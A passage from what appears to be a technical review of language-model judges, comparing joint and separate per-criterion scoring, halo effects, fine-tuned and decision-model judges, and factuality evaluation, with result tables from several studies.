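SARA uses the separate verdict as the target to match, but that verdict may be wrong. The researchers checked the accuracy of the HealthBench verdicts by comparing them with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

| Judge | Separate calls | Joint call | Joint call after SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
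| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Before training, two judges agreed more with GPT-4.1 in separate calls, and the other two agreed more in joint calls. The study concludes that SARA does not harm the quality of the verdicts, but Qwen3-8B's agreement in joint calls fell by 4.2 points, almost to the level of its separate calls. This drop would be expected if training pulls the joint verdicts towards separate verdicts that are worse. However, Llama-3.1-8B improved under the same conditions, and there were too few conversations for either change to mean much. GPT-4.1 is also a model, so agreement with it is weaker evidence of quality than agreement with people.

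The researchers acknowledge that related items may sometimes give the judge useful context, and that their method cannot tell helpful context from harmful interference.

### Separate calls and halo in the essay audit

The best evidence that separate calls reduce halo comes from Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges. After the main study, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Brazilian essays, scoring each of the five competencies in a separate request. The median residual halo, which is the correlation left after subtracting the estimated quality of each essay, fell from .31 to .16, and residual halo fell for five of the six judges.

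Sunkavalli did not register this test in advance and labels it exploratory. Part of the drop may also be unrelated to general impressions, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7 and their scores varied somewhat from run to run. In a joint call, a run that starts harshly can produce five harsh scores, and this shared error counts as halo. In separate calls, the random errors are independent, which weakens the correlations between scores. Still, the drop is large and the essays were the same, so the single request clearly contributed to the halo.

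The remaining .16 could come from an impression the judge forms again in each request, or from the method's assumption that every essay has a single level of quality. The .16 can't come from one score influencing another within a reply.

The audit reports the halo effect in the separate scores but not how well they agree with human scores. It therefore can't show whether separate scoring would have given the students more accurate scores.

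### The effect on agreement with people

PRIMEAPE is the most direct test of accuracy. It contains 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, human annotators chose the better answer or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In one pair, the user asks for the name of Chris Tucker's first film, and one answer gives the right title while the other gives a wrong one. The annotator preferred the correct answer on truthfulness and overall quality and marked the other three criteria as ties.

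Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro down to small open models. Each judged the pairs on all criteria in one call and on each criterion in a separate call, with and without giving a one- or two-sentence reason before each verdict. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over judges, criteria and languages.

| | Verdicts only | Reason before each verdict |
|---|---|---|
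| Joint call | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| Separate calls | 38.1 | 36.6 |

When judges gave no reasons, scoring each criterion in a separate call barely changed their agreement with people (−0.2 points). When they did give reasons, separate calls lowered agreement by 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse. Formatting errors do not explain the drop, because agreement still fell by 2.3 points among the seven judges that reliably gave readable verdicts.

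Some features of the experiment favour joint calls. Mikhailov and colleagues chose the prompt wording for each language by how well it worked in joint calls, then adapted it for separate calls. The annotators also answered all five questions on one form. The guidelines told them to judge each criterion independently, but if their verdicts influenced one another anyway, a judge in a joint call could match them better because its verdicts could influence one another too. Each pair had one annotator, with a second person reviewing the work, so the experiment did not measure how well two annotators would have agreed.

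It is also surprising that giving reasons lowered agreement in separate calls, because writing an analysis before the score had helped GPT-3.5. But Hu and colleagues averaged 20 runs in the GPT-3.5 experiment, while Mikhailov and colleagues used one run per judge.

The results by criterion suggest a possible explanation. The last column shows how macro-F1 changed when separate calls also asked for reasons.

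| Criterion | Human ties | Macro-F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, joint call | Macro-F1 of always answering "tie" | Effect of adding reasons to separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 58.5 | 15.0 | −1.3 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 40.2 | 17.2 | +0.1 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 53.2 | 27.8 | −4.6 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 46.1 | 39.4 | −1.7 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 49.1 | 7.0 | +0.3 |

People called most pairs a tie on truthfulness and nearly all a tie on safety, while the judges declared far fewer ties. The judges' reasons averaged 65 words in separate calls and 33 in joint calls. A judge that writes at length about truthfulness alone may find a difference that people did not see or did not think important. This would fit with the large loss on truthfulness and no loss on overall quality, where people rarely declared ties. It fits less well with the smaller loss on safety, where people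 declared even more ties than on truthfulness.

The safety figures are weak evidence. The French and Spanish sets each contain only one pair on which the annotator saw a difference in safety, and the Urdu set contains two, so one verdict can change a language's score considerably. The averages still give every language equal weight.

Reading the reasons does not help a user spot wrong verdicts, because the judges generally gave coherent arguments for them. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, people who read its reasons could correctly identify that verdict 87% of the time. Only 2% of these reasons pointed to the human label instead.

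### Smaller judges and longer rubrics

Another comparison from the same year favours separate calls. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges decide whether medical and scientific answers met the items of a rubric written for each question. The answers came from two small models, so there were eight combinations of judge, model and subject. Joint calls were less accurate than separate ones in seven of the eight, and their verdicts were less repeatable in seven.

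Joint calls hurt the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most. It approved more items at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and in the middle. As a result, it approved more of the items that an answer met, but also more that the answer did not meet. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards for training. For each question, the model being trained wrote eight answers and learned from the differences between their rewards, so it learned nothing when all eight rewards were equal. Equal rewards were more common with joint calls in all eight combinations, but the effect on the trained models was small. Models trained with separate calls had the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

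This result seems to contradict PRIMEAPE, since the judges here also explained each verdict before giving it. But Zhang and colleagues used weaker judges and more specific criteria, and their judges graded one answer at a time instead of comparing two. They also used the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct labels, whereas PRIMEAPE used human labels. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, but judge strength is a plausible candidate, because the larger of the two judges lost much less in joint calls.

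The experiments agree more about the effect of asking judges for explanations. Zhang and colleagues used a separate call for each criterion and had the judge explain its verdict beforehand, afterward or not at all. Accuracy was highest with the explanation after the verdict in five of eight combinations. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then stick to it. If so, anchoring can happen within a single criterion, and separate calls would not prevent it.

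### Less halo without more accuracy

Separate calls can reduce halo without making any of the scores more accurate, because halo depends on whether a judge's errors on different criteria fall on the same answers, while accuracy depends on how many errors there are. Suppose a judge grades four answers on factuality and toxicity and makes one mistake on each criterion. It is right on three of the four answers for each criterion whether or not both mistakes fall on the same answer, but halo can be lower when they fall on different answers.

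| Answer | Joint call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong on both | wrong on factuality |
| 2 | right on both | right on both |
| 3 | right on both | wrong on toxicity |
| 4 | right on both | right on both |

The judge is 75% accurate on each criterion whether it scores both in one call or each in a separate call. Both mistakes fall on the same answer in the joint call, as they would if a bad impression on one criterion had spread to the other. Separate calls remove this halo effect, and the mistakes fall on different answers.

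With graded scores, the effect depends on how someone uses them. Let σ² be the variance of the error on each criterion and ρ the correlation between the errors on any two criteria. Then

error variance of a sum of n scores = nσ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

error variance of the difference between two scores = 2σ² × (1 − ρ)

If ρ falls from .31 to .16, as the median halo did in the essay audit, and σ² stays the same, the error variance of a total of five scores falls from 11.2σ² to 8.2σ². The total improves, even though no single score does, because less correlated errors cancel more when added. The error variance of the difference between two scores rises from 1.38σ² to 1.68σ², because subtraction cancels shared errors and less of the error is now shared.

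The second result matters for anyone who wants a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Sunkavalli recommends making separate calls for this and checking that the differences between scores are reliable. The check is essential because lower halo makes the differences less reliable if the errors on each criterion stay as large as before. Separate calls improve the profile only if they make the individual scores more accurate, which the audit did not measure.

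In PRIMEAPE, people preferred different answers on different criteria in only 10.2% of pairs, so separate calls had little opportunity to do better. Pairs chosen because the criteria conflict, like those of Xiong and colleagues, would be a better test.

### What separate calls cost

The main expense of separate calls is that the judge has to read the question and the answer again for every criterion. If the shared part of the prompt has T tokens and each of n criteria takes another k tokens, the input is

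joint call: T + nk

separate calls: n × (T + k)

If the shared part of the prompt is 1,000 tokens and each of five criteria is 50, a single request uses 1,250 input tokens and five separate requests use 5,250. Separate requests also add to the output, since the reasons in PRIMEAPE were about twice as long when requested separately. The requests can run at the same time, so the user need not wait five times as long. Many providers charge less for text that repeats at the start of several prompts, so it can save money to put the question and answer first and the criterion last.

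The total can still be modest for a benchmark. Judging every PRIMEAPE pair once with all twelve judges took 26,460 joint calls or 132,300 separate ones, and the whole experiment, with several prompts and conditions, cost an estimated $660. Training can take many more calls. The medical training set of Zhang and colleagues has 17,011 questions, and the model writes eight answers to each, so one pass through the data needs about 136,000 joint calls. With ten rubric items per question, it would need about 1.4 million separate ones.

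SARA still scores all criteria in one request, but its trained judges write longer replies, which offsets part of the saving. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B's average reply grew from 405 to 611 tokens after training.

Separate calls make the most sense for a developer with a small judge and a long rubric. With a stronger judge and a handful of criteria, it might be more useful to make the same number of joint calls. For five criteria, five separate calls yield one verdict on each, while five joint calls yield five. Changing the order of the criteria in each joint call and averaging the verdicts would reduce both random error and the effect of order.

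## Judges trained for evaluation

SARA trains a judge to assess different criteria independently, but most developers who train a judge mainly want a small model they can run cheaply on their own hardware. This lets them keep private data in-house and avoid changes when a provider updates its service. Whether the training also improves single-criterion judging depends largely on how the criteria appear in the training data.

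### How training can help or harm

Developers usually make a fine-tuned judge in three steps.

1. They collect examples, each with a user's request, one or two answers, and a verdict from a person or a stronger model.
2. They choose a fixed template for the prompt and the reply, either for pointwise grading or for pairwise comparison.
3. They train a model to reproduce the recorded replies.

The training lowers the loss

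L = −Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the recorded reply. Reading the criterion lowers this loss only if the criterion helps to predict the verdict.

Suppose the data contain the two answers about winter twice, once with factuality as the criterion and once with toxicity. The insulting answer wins on factuality and the polite one wins on toxicity. A model has to use the criterion to do better than chance on these two examples, because the rest of the input is the same in both.

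If every training example asks about overall quality, the model can ignore the part of the prompt that names the criterion without becoming less accurate in training. A user who later types "factuality" there may still get a verdict on overall quality. Naming many criteria in the training data doesn't fully solve this, because an answer that is better on one criterion is often better on the others too. Reading which criterion the prompt names then makes the model only slightly more accurate in training.

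### Four early judges

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of fine-tuned judges on single criteria. It covers four judges, all built on open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

| Judge | Starting model | Task in training |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | Scoring two answers side by side |
| PandaLM | LLaMA | Choosing the better of two answers |
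| Auto-J | LLaMA 2 Chat | Both choosing and grading |
| Prometheus | LLaMA 2 Chat | Grading one answer against a rubric |

Each judge did well on test data similar to its training data. JudgeLM was 82.4% accurate on its own test set, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. Prometheus's scores correlated with the labels on its test set at .86, compared with .74 for GPT-4's scores.

Prometheus matched 54.2% of the labels on JudgeLM's test set when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades. It matched only 24.6% when it had to score both answers in one request.

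The judges also often chose polished answers over correct ones. LLMBar is a test set with four groups of pairs in which the incorrect answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges chose the correct answer 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge and the group, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time.

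### Factuality, toxicity and safety

Huang and colleagues used three datasets to test judges on single criteria. The judges graded one text at a time for factuality on HaluEval, which contains summaries, dialogue and answers to questions, and for toxicity on ToxicChat. On SALAD-Bench, which tests safety, the judges chose the safer of two answers.

The researchers adapted each judge's prompt to name the criterion. They also ran Auto-J and Prometheus with their original prompts. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

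| Judge and prompt | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, summaries | HaluEval, dialogue | ToxicChat | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, adapted | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 98.8 |
| GPT-3.5, adapted | 57.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Auto-J, adapted | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 86.9 |
| Auto-J, original | 59.6 | 53.5 | 64.5 | 87.7 | 71.8 |
| Prometheus, adapted | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 77.1 | – |
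| Prometheus, original | 48.9 | 46.6 | 53.4 | 81.2 | – |
| JudgeLM, adapted | – | – | – | – | 82.5 |
| PandaLM, adapted | – | – | – | – | 57.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges fall far behind on every criterion and are "incapable of aspect-specific evaluation". They argue that the adapted prompts made little difference because Auto-J and Prometheus had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

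The results mostly support the first part of the conclusion. GPT-4 beat every fine-tuned judge on every dataset, although Auto-J was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 on HaluEval's questions. On ToxicChat, GPT-4's lead over the fine-tuned judges is larger in F1 than in accuracy, with GPT-4 scoring 82.8, Prometheus 58.1 and Auto-J 52.2.

The second part rests on eight comparisons on HaluEval and ToxicChat. The adapted prompt lowered accuracy in all eight, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. We would expect this from judges that ignore the criterion, but it isn't proof, because a judge could change many verdicts and gain as many correct ones as it lost. The change to Auto-J's prompt was also very small. On HaluEval, the new wording only asked for a grade "about factuality" and a final rating for factuality, without defining the term.

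SALAD-Bench is an exception, since Auto-J's accuracy there rose from 71.77% to 86.88% with the adapted prompt, which suggests that the judge can use a stated criterion. Besides naming safety, the adapted prompt replaced a general instruction to find the key differences between the answers with a definition of unsafe language that covered profanity, insults and threats. The definition may explain the improvement, or criteria may be easier to apply when comparing answers directly.

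However, the size of this gain is doubtful. GPT-4's F1 on SALAD-Bench was only 65.6 despite its accuracy of 98.8%, probably because the F1 average includes a "tie" label that is never correct. If so, F1 cannot rise much above two thirds, and a 15-point gain in accuracy should raise it by about 10 points. Auto-J's F1 rose by only 4.8, which would fit an accuracy gain of about 7 points. In a later experiment on the same dataset, the study reports Auto-J's accuracy as 72.76% without specifying the prompt. The adapted prompt probably helped, but perhaps by only half the reported 15 points.

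The study also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only with adapted prompts, so although they did better than the fine-tuned judges, it doesn't show that naming the criterion in the prompt was the reason. They might have done nearly as well with a generic prompt, since naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo only modestly in the experiment by Murugadoss and colleagues. GPT-4 also had more factual knowledge than the small open models of 2023, which helps with spotting false claims whatever the prompt contains.

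### Did training turn the judges into classifiers?

Huang and colleagues attribute their results to fine-tuning on one task with one template, which they argue turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. Such a model maps inputs like its training data to a few fixed labels and loses its general ability to follow instructions.

To test this, they trained three new models on each of the four judges' datasets. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna that wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same Vicuna with its text output replaced by a layer that directly predicts a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth the size of Vicuna.

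| Test set and measure | Vicuna, written verdict | Vicuna, classifier | DeBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, accuracy | 82.4% | 82.2% | 81.3% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM, accuracy | 72.4% | 70.9% | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J, agreement | 47.6% | 46.8% | 31.7% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus, correlation | .83 | .85 | .84 | .74 |

DeBERTa nearly matched the much larger models on three of the four test sets. The researchers suggest that it did worse on the Auto-J test set because many examples exceed its 512-token limit. The three models also gave similar verdicts. On the Prometheus test set, their scores correlated with one another at .95 or above, but with GPT-4's scores at only about .63.

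These results show that a model can do well on such test sets without the abilities of a large language model, so a high score there is weak evidence that a judge reads its instructions. The four released judges may still work differently from DeBERTa internally, because models trained on the same labels tend to agree however they work.

There is more direct evidence that training damaged the judges' ability to follow instructions. When told to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their usual output format and gave the verdict first. Adding worked examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test set from 68.2% to 41.1%, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%.

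Huang and colleagues did not run the starting models, LLaMA 2 Chat and Vicuna, on HaluEval, ToxicChat and SALAD-Bench with the adapted prompts. These small models from 2023 may never have been able to apply a criterion reliably, in which case training removed little of that ability.

The researchers still found a use for fine-tuned judges. They measured how uncertain a judge was about its next token, averaged over its reply:

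H = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Here T is the length of the reply and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. Subtracting the starting model's H leaves the part of the uncertainty that comes from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judge's verdict was kept for the half of the examples with lower uncertainty, and GPT-4 judged the rest. On SALAD-Bench, this raised accuracy from JudgeLM's 82.8% to 96.4%, close to GPT-4's 98.8%, with half as many calls to GPT-4.

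### Before and after training on overall preferences

Xiong and colleagues compared fine-tuned judges with their starting models on multimodal prompts. Three of the judges started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and were trained mainly on overall preferences. In about three quarters of the test pairs, people preferred different answers on different criteria. Each table cell gives the result for open-ended prompts, then for reasoning problems.

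| Judge | Accuracy per criterion | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 54.4%, 55.3% | 36.1%, 66.1% | 17.3%, 25.6% |
| R1-Reward | 55.8%, 54.5% | 45.6%, 62.4% | 20.4%, 24.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.7%, 53.2% | 39.3%, 49.5% | 18.0%, 16.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2%, 59.5% | 16.5%, 22.0% | 8.4%, 13.2% |

UnifiedReward is the clearest case of training making a judge worse at scoring criteria separately. On reasoning problems, its accuracy on single criteria was 4 points higher than the starting model's. But when the criteria conflicted, it picked different winners for them in only 22% of pairs, compared with 66% for the starting model. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this drop.

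The share of open-ended pairs on which the judge got every criterion right even rose, from 9.4% to 18.1%. That rise doesn't show that it separates the criteria better, because the criteria didn't conflict in 93 of the 299 pairs. A judge that picked one winner per pair at random and named it on every criterion would get about 16% of the pairs entirely right.

Training on overall preferences doesn't always do this much damage. R1-Reward separated criteria somewhat better than the starting model on open-ended prompts and about as well on reasoning. All three judges were more accurate on whether an answer makes good use of the image. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on overall preferences does not carry over to specific criteria, and recommend training on the criteria themselves.

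Three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other developers had trained to solve multimodal reasoning problems showed a similar loss. Their training rewarded only overall correctness, and they became worse at recognising conflicts between criteria when judging reasoning.

### Training on many criteria

Prometheus was an early attempt to train a judge to follow the criterion it is given. Its developers wrote thousands of criteria, and each training example includes a rubric that describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The prompt instructs the judge to assess the answer "strictly based on the given score rubric".

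Prometheus was trained for evaluation, but it still did poorly at judging qualities separately. It was the least accurate judge in Huang and colleagues' tests on HaluEval and ToxicChat. Hu and colleagues tested whether it could tell criteria apart by changing the criterion while keeping the damaged text the same, and found that it confused criteria more than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did.

Its successor, Prometheus 2, also expects one criterion at a time. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which evaluates judges of how AI agents use software tools, therefore ran it four times on each record, changing only the rubric, to collect four scores. The same design could test whether the scores follow the rubric if each record had a human label for each criterion and those labels sometimes differed between criteria.

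M-Prometheus, a multilingual version from 2025, uses the same five-level format. *BoRP* (2026) used the 14-billion-parameter M-Prometheus model as a baseline, with one rubric for an internal set of Chinese conversations and another for an English dataset. Because the answers changed along with the rubric, this comparison can't isolate the rubric's effect either.

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on their synthetic pairs of responses, in which changing the criterion reverses which response is preferred. The model followed the stated criterion or context better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on held-out examples and on other datasets, including one from a different research group.

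This is the best evidence that training can teach a judge to follow a criterion, because the test reverses the criterion and checks whether the verdict changes. But these pairs are fairly easy, and the model may do worse when it has to find a subtle factual error in an otherwise better answer.

### The training method also matters

*RewardAnything* compared several ways of training judges on stated criteria, called principles. The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. They trained their model from Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote several evaluations of the same answers, and the training favoured the evaluations whose scores and rankings were closest to the labels.

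| Version | Pairs ranked correctly under new principles |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with principles | 81.9% |
| The same, without principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples | 62.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with principles, but no reasoning at test time | 73.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model 9 points worse, even though every training example included a principle. The researchers think it memorised the examples instead of learning to apply principles in general. The result supports Huang and colleagues' account of overfitting and adds the comparison with the starting model that their study lacked. It also suggests that poor results from fine-tuned judges may come as much from the training method as from the data.

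The table also shows roughly how much the principle contributes. A judge that never saw the principle still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, because some answers were better under almost any principle. Seeing the principle added 14.5 percentage points. But the answers in this test came from models told to follow that principle, so a new principle also meant new answers. Four language models supplied the labels, and people checked the resulting rankings.

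Another test used RM-Bench, which includes difficult pairs in which a short, correct answer competes with a detailed, well-formatted but incorrect one. Given a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length, RewardAnything chose correctly on 84.4% of these pairs, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-8B and 69.5% for GPT-4.1 with the same principle. The researchers also varied the principle while keeping the answers the same, and accuracy was highest when clear, structured rules put the right goal first. The verdicts therefore responded to the principle, but the researchers counted only how often they matched one fixed label. They did not check whether a different principle produced the verdict it called for.

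### Rubrics that don't have to change the verdict

Many recent judges read a rubric and do well on standard benchmarks, but those results don't show that the rubric controls the verdict. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, describe judging as

π(y | x, c, m)

which is the probability of verdict y given the answers x, the evaluation context c and the mode m, such as pointwise or pairwise. The context includes the rubric. They trained their judge in three stages, on examples with explicit rubrics, on pairs of biased and unbiased judgments, and on agreement between the two modes.

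Training raised the 8-billion-parameter FairJudge's agreement with human labels on PandaLM's test set from 69.6% to 76.8%. Its score on RewardBench, a broad benchmark of preferences, also rose from 82.1% to 84.8%. The older JudgeLM scored only 46.6% on RewardBench, so newer judges can learn from judging data without losing as much accuracy on other tests.

Yang and colleagues claim that the training makes the judge more adaptable to new criteria. In their notation, the natural test of this claim is to change c while keeping x and m the same, but their experiments measure agreement with labels, consistency between modes, and speed.

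A judge can also learn from rubrics that are almost redundant. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed up to three rubric items from each example in a dataset where most examples had at least seven, then retrained a judge. Accuracy, originally 95.65%, stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%. They conclude that many of the items were unnecessary. The judge may instead have relied mainly on the answers, in which case it would have done nearly as well with no rubric. Removing all the items, or replacing them with items from another example, would distinguish between these explanations.

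For their own system, the researchers first train a model to write a short rubric for each pair of answers. When collecting data, they keep a rubric only if it leads a judge to the answer that people preferred overall. Every rubric in the training data points to the overall winner, so a judge that ignored the rubric and chose the better answer would do almost as well. Fine-tuning the judge added little. Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks when given the generated rubrics, and the fine-tuned version averaged 87.0%.

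Better rubrics can still help models judge overall preferences. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models judged hardly any better with principles they had written themselves, but significantly better when those principles were filtered. The correct answer in each pair was the same whichever principles were used, so this test also measures how well principles support one overall verdict.

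### Reward models with one output per attribute

Some reward models avoid the problem of reading a criterion by having a separate output for each one. The model turns the request and the answer into a list of internal numbers, h, and then computes

scores = W × h + b

Each row of W, with its entry in b, produces the score for one attribute, such as correctness or verbosity. A user can read the correctness score directly, and a developer can combine the scores into one overall reward with a weighted sum. However, adding or redefining an attribute requires new labels and more training.

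A model with a separate output for each quality may not judge the qualities separately, because every output is computed from the same vector h and learns only as much separation as the labels contain. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant replies with human ratings on several attributes, Rao and Callison-Burch found a correlation of .94 between the correctness and helpfulness ratings, so the two share about 88% of their variation. A model trained on these ratings could use its helpfulness score as its correctness score and still appear accurate.

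Liu and colleagues included two such models, ArmoRM and SteerLM-RM, in their comparison, but tested only which answer each preferred overall. ArmoRM chose the correct answer in 82.2% of RM-Bench's easy pairs and 49.8% of its hard pairs, where style and correctness conflict. On the hard pairs, its correctness score may have favored the wrong answer, or it may have favored the right one but been outweighed by the scores for other attributes. Reading the correctness score alone would show which happened. It would also be equivalent to changing the criterion in a prompt.

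### Decision models

The latest trained judges are explicitly classifiers. These decision models receive an answer and a list of questions, and return a probability for each permitted reply to each question without writing any text. Unlike a classifier for one fixed task, a decision model takes the criterion as part of its input, so being a classifier doesn't by itself prevent a judge from using different criteria.

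Rao and Callison-Burch tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decider is a version of Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on 626,000 examples, about 530,000 of which come from tasksource, a collection of datasets. TypeSafe has not disclosed how it trained Jev.

The study compared the decision models with three cheaper general-purpose judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All received the same criterion texts for 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine sets of human judgments. The general-purpose judges scored each criterion in a separate call in the main experiment, while the decision models received all the criteria for an answer in one request.

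| Result in 27 comparisons with general-purpose judges | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate | 4 | 8 |
| Significantly less accurate | 4 | 5 |
| No significant difference | 19 | 14 |

The general-purpose judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, depending on the judge and on whether it scored criteria separately or together. A trained judge can therefore now compete on many criteria with at least the cheaper versions of current general-purpose models. This is a large change from 2024, when GPT-4 beat every fine-tuned judge on all three of Huang and colleagues' datasets.

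Some of the Decider's advantage may come from its training data, which included HelpSteer2's labels. It matched 63.1% of the human ratings on HelpSteer2, against 54.6% for the best general-purpose judge, but giving every answer the same score on each attribute would have matched 60.0%. The Decider's result on essays by English learners is more impressive. It matched 47.1% of those ratings, while the general-purpose judges matched between 14.1% and 29.8%. The researchers have no explanation for the difference.

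The study scored the same answers on several criteria, but it did not test whether a decision model's verdict changes when the correct verdict does, or whether questions in the same request influence one another. Where human ratings on different criteria are nearly identical, as on HelpSteer2, a model could match many of them without separating the criteria. A more direct test would reverse each criterion while keeping the answer the same, as Bagaria and colleagues did with a general-purpose judge.

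Decision models and general-purpose judges often make the same errors, so using one to check the other helps less than their different designs suggest. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the ordinal ratings on which Jev was most confident and wrong. The general-purpose judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending the less certain verdicts to a general-purpose judge, as Huang and colleagues had done with GPT-4, improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Agreement between the two kinds of judge on a factuality score is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

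## Judging factuality alone

Two judges can agree on a wrong factuality score because both make the same factual error. A judge can usually detect an insult just from the answer's text, but the text alone doesn't show whether the Earth is closest to the Sun in January or in July. The judge must have learned this in training, look it up, or get the correct answer from the user. Naming factuality in the prompt doesn't provide the correct answer, which may be why the sentence Lail and Markham added about false claims brought no reliable gain on RewardBench 2's factuality questions.

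*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar evidence from FELM, a 2023 benchmark of ChatGPT responses with labelled errors. Judges based on GPT-4 were far from reliable at finding the errors. Giving the judges retrieved evidence helped consistently, but step-by-step reasoning helped only the stronger model.

### Three tasks called factuality

Evaluators use the word "factuality" for three different tasks. Suppose a school handout wrongly gives July as the month when the Earth is closest to the Sun. A chatbot with access to the handout is asked for the month and answers "July".

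| Task | What the judge has to decide | Verdict on "July" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a document (groundedness) | Does the handout support the answer? | pass |
| Agreement with a reference answer | Does it match the answer key, "early January"? | fail |
| Truth about the world | Is the Earth closest to the Sun in July? | fail |

If the teacher had copied the answer key from the handout, "July" would pass the second check too.

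A judge can agree with people more closely on groundedness than on correctness. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's scores with human scores for a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.400 for groundedness and 0.144 for correctness. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4's average score was close to the human average for groundedness (1.67 against 1.63) but further above it for correctness (1.44 against 1.24). The judge saw the passages the chatbot had retrieved, which are enough to check groundedness but may not be enough to check correctness. The figures come from one run of one small chatbot.

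Comparing a short answer with a correct reference is the easiest of the three tasks. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with reference answers agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the same 4,160 responses to factual questions, and they agreed on 98.2%.

These figures depend on the judge accepting the reference as correct. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference. The judge should therefore accept an answer that matches the false reference and reject the true answer. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with false references drawn at random from other questions.

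| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference. GPT-4o scored about 50%, which is what a judge would score by rejecting every answer. Accuracy hardly fell when the false reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instruction when it didn't conflict with what they would have answered. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points, although it helped when the false references were plausible.

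A judge is right to overrule a false reference when the user wants to know what is true. But a judge with outdated knowledge could also overrule a correct new reference. This risk may be smaller for facts that change often, because Lee and colleagues found that judges followed false references about such facts more readily.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. When Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had ChatGPT write biographies, each contained about 35 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences combined facts that Wikipedia supported with others that it didn't. A single yes/no verdict on such a text says very little. FActScore instead works in four steps:

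1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each containing one piece of information.
2. A search program finds relevant passages in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. A model decides whether the passages support each claim.
4. The score is the share of claims with support.

This share is the answer's precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims

FActScore is designed to measure support by a source the user trusts, not universal truth. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), introduced in 2024, comes closer to testing truth about the world. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE runs web searches for each fact and judges the fact by the results.

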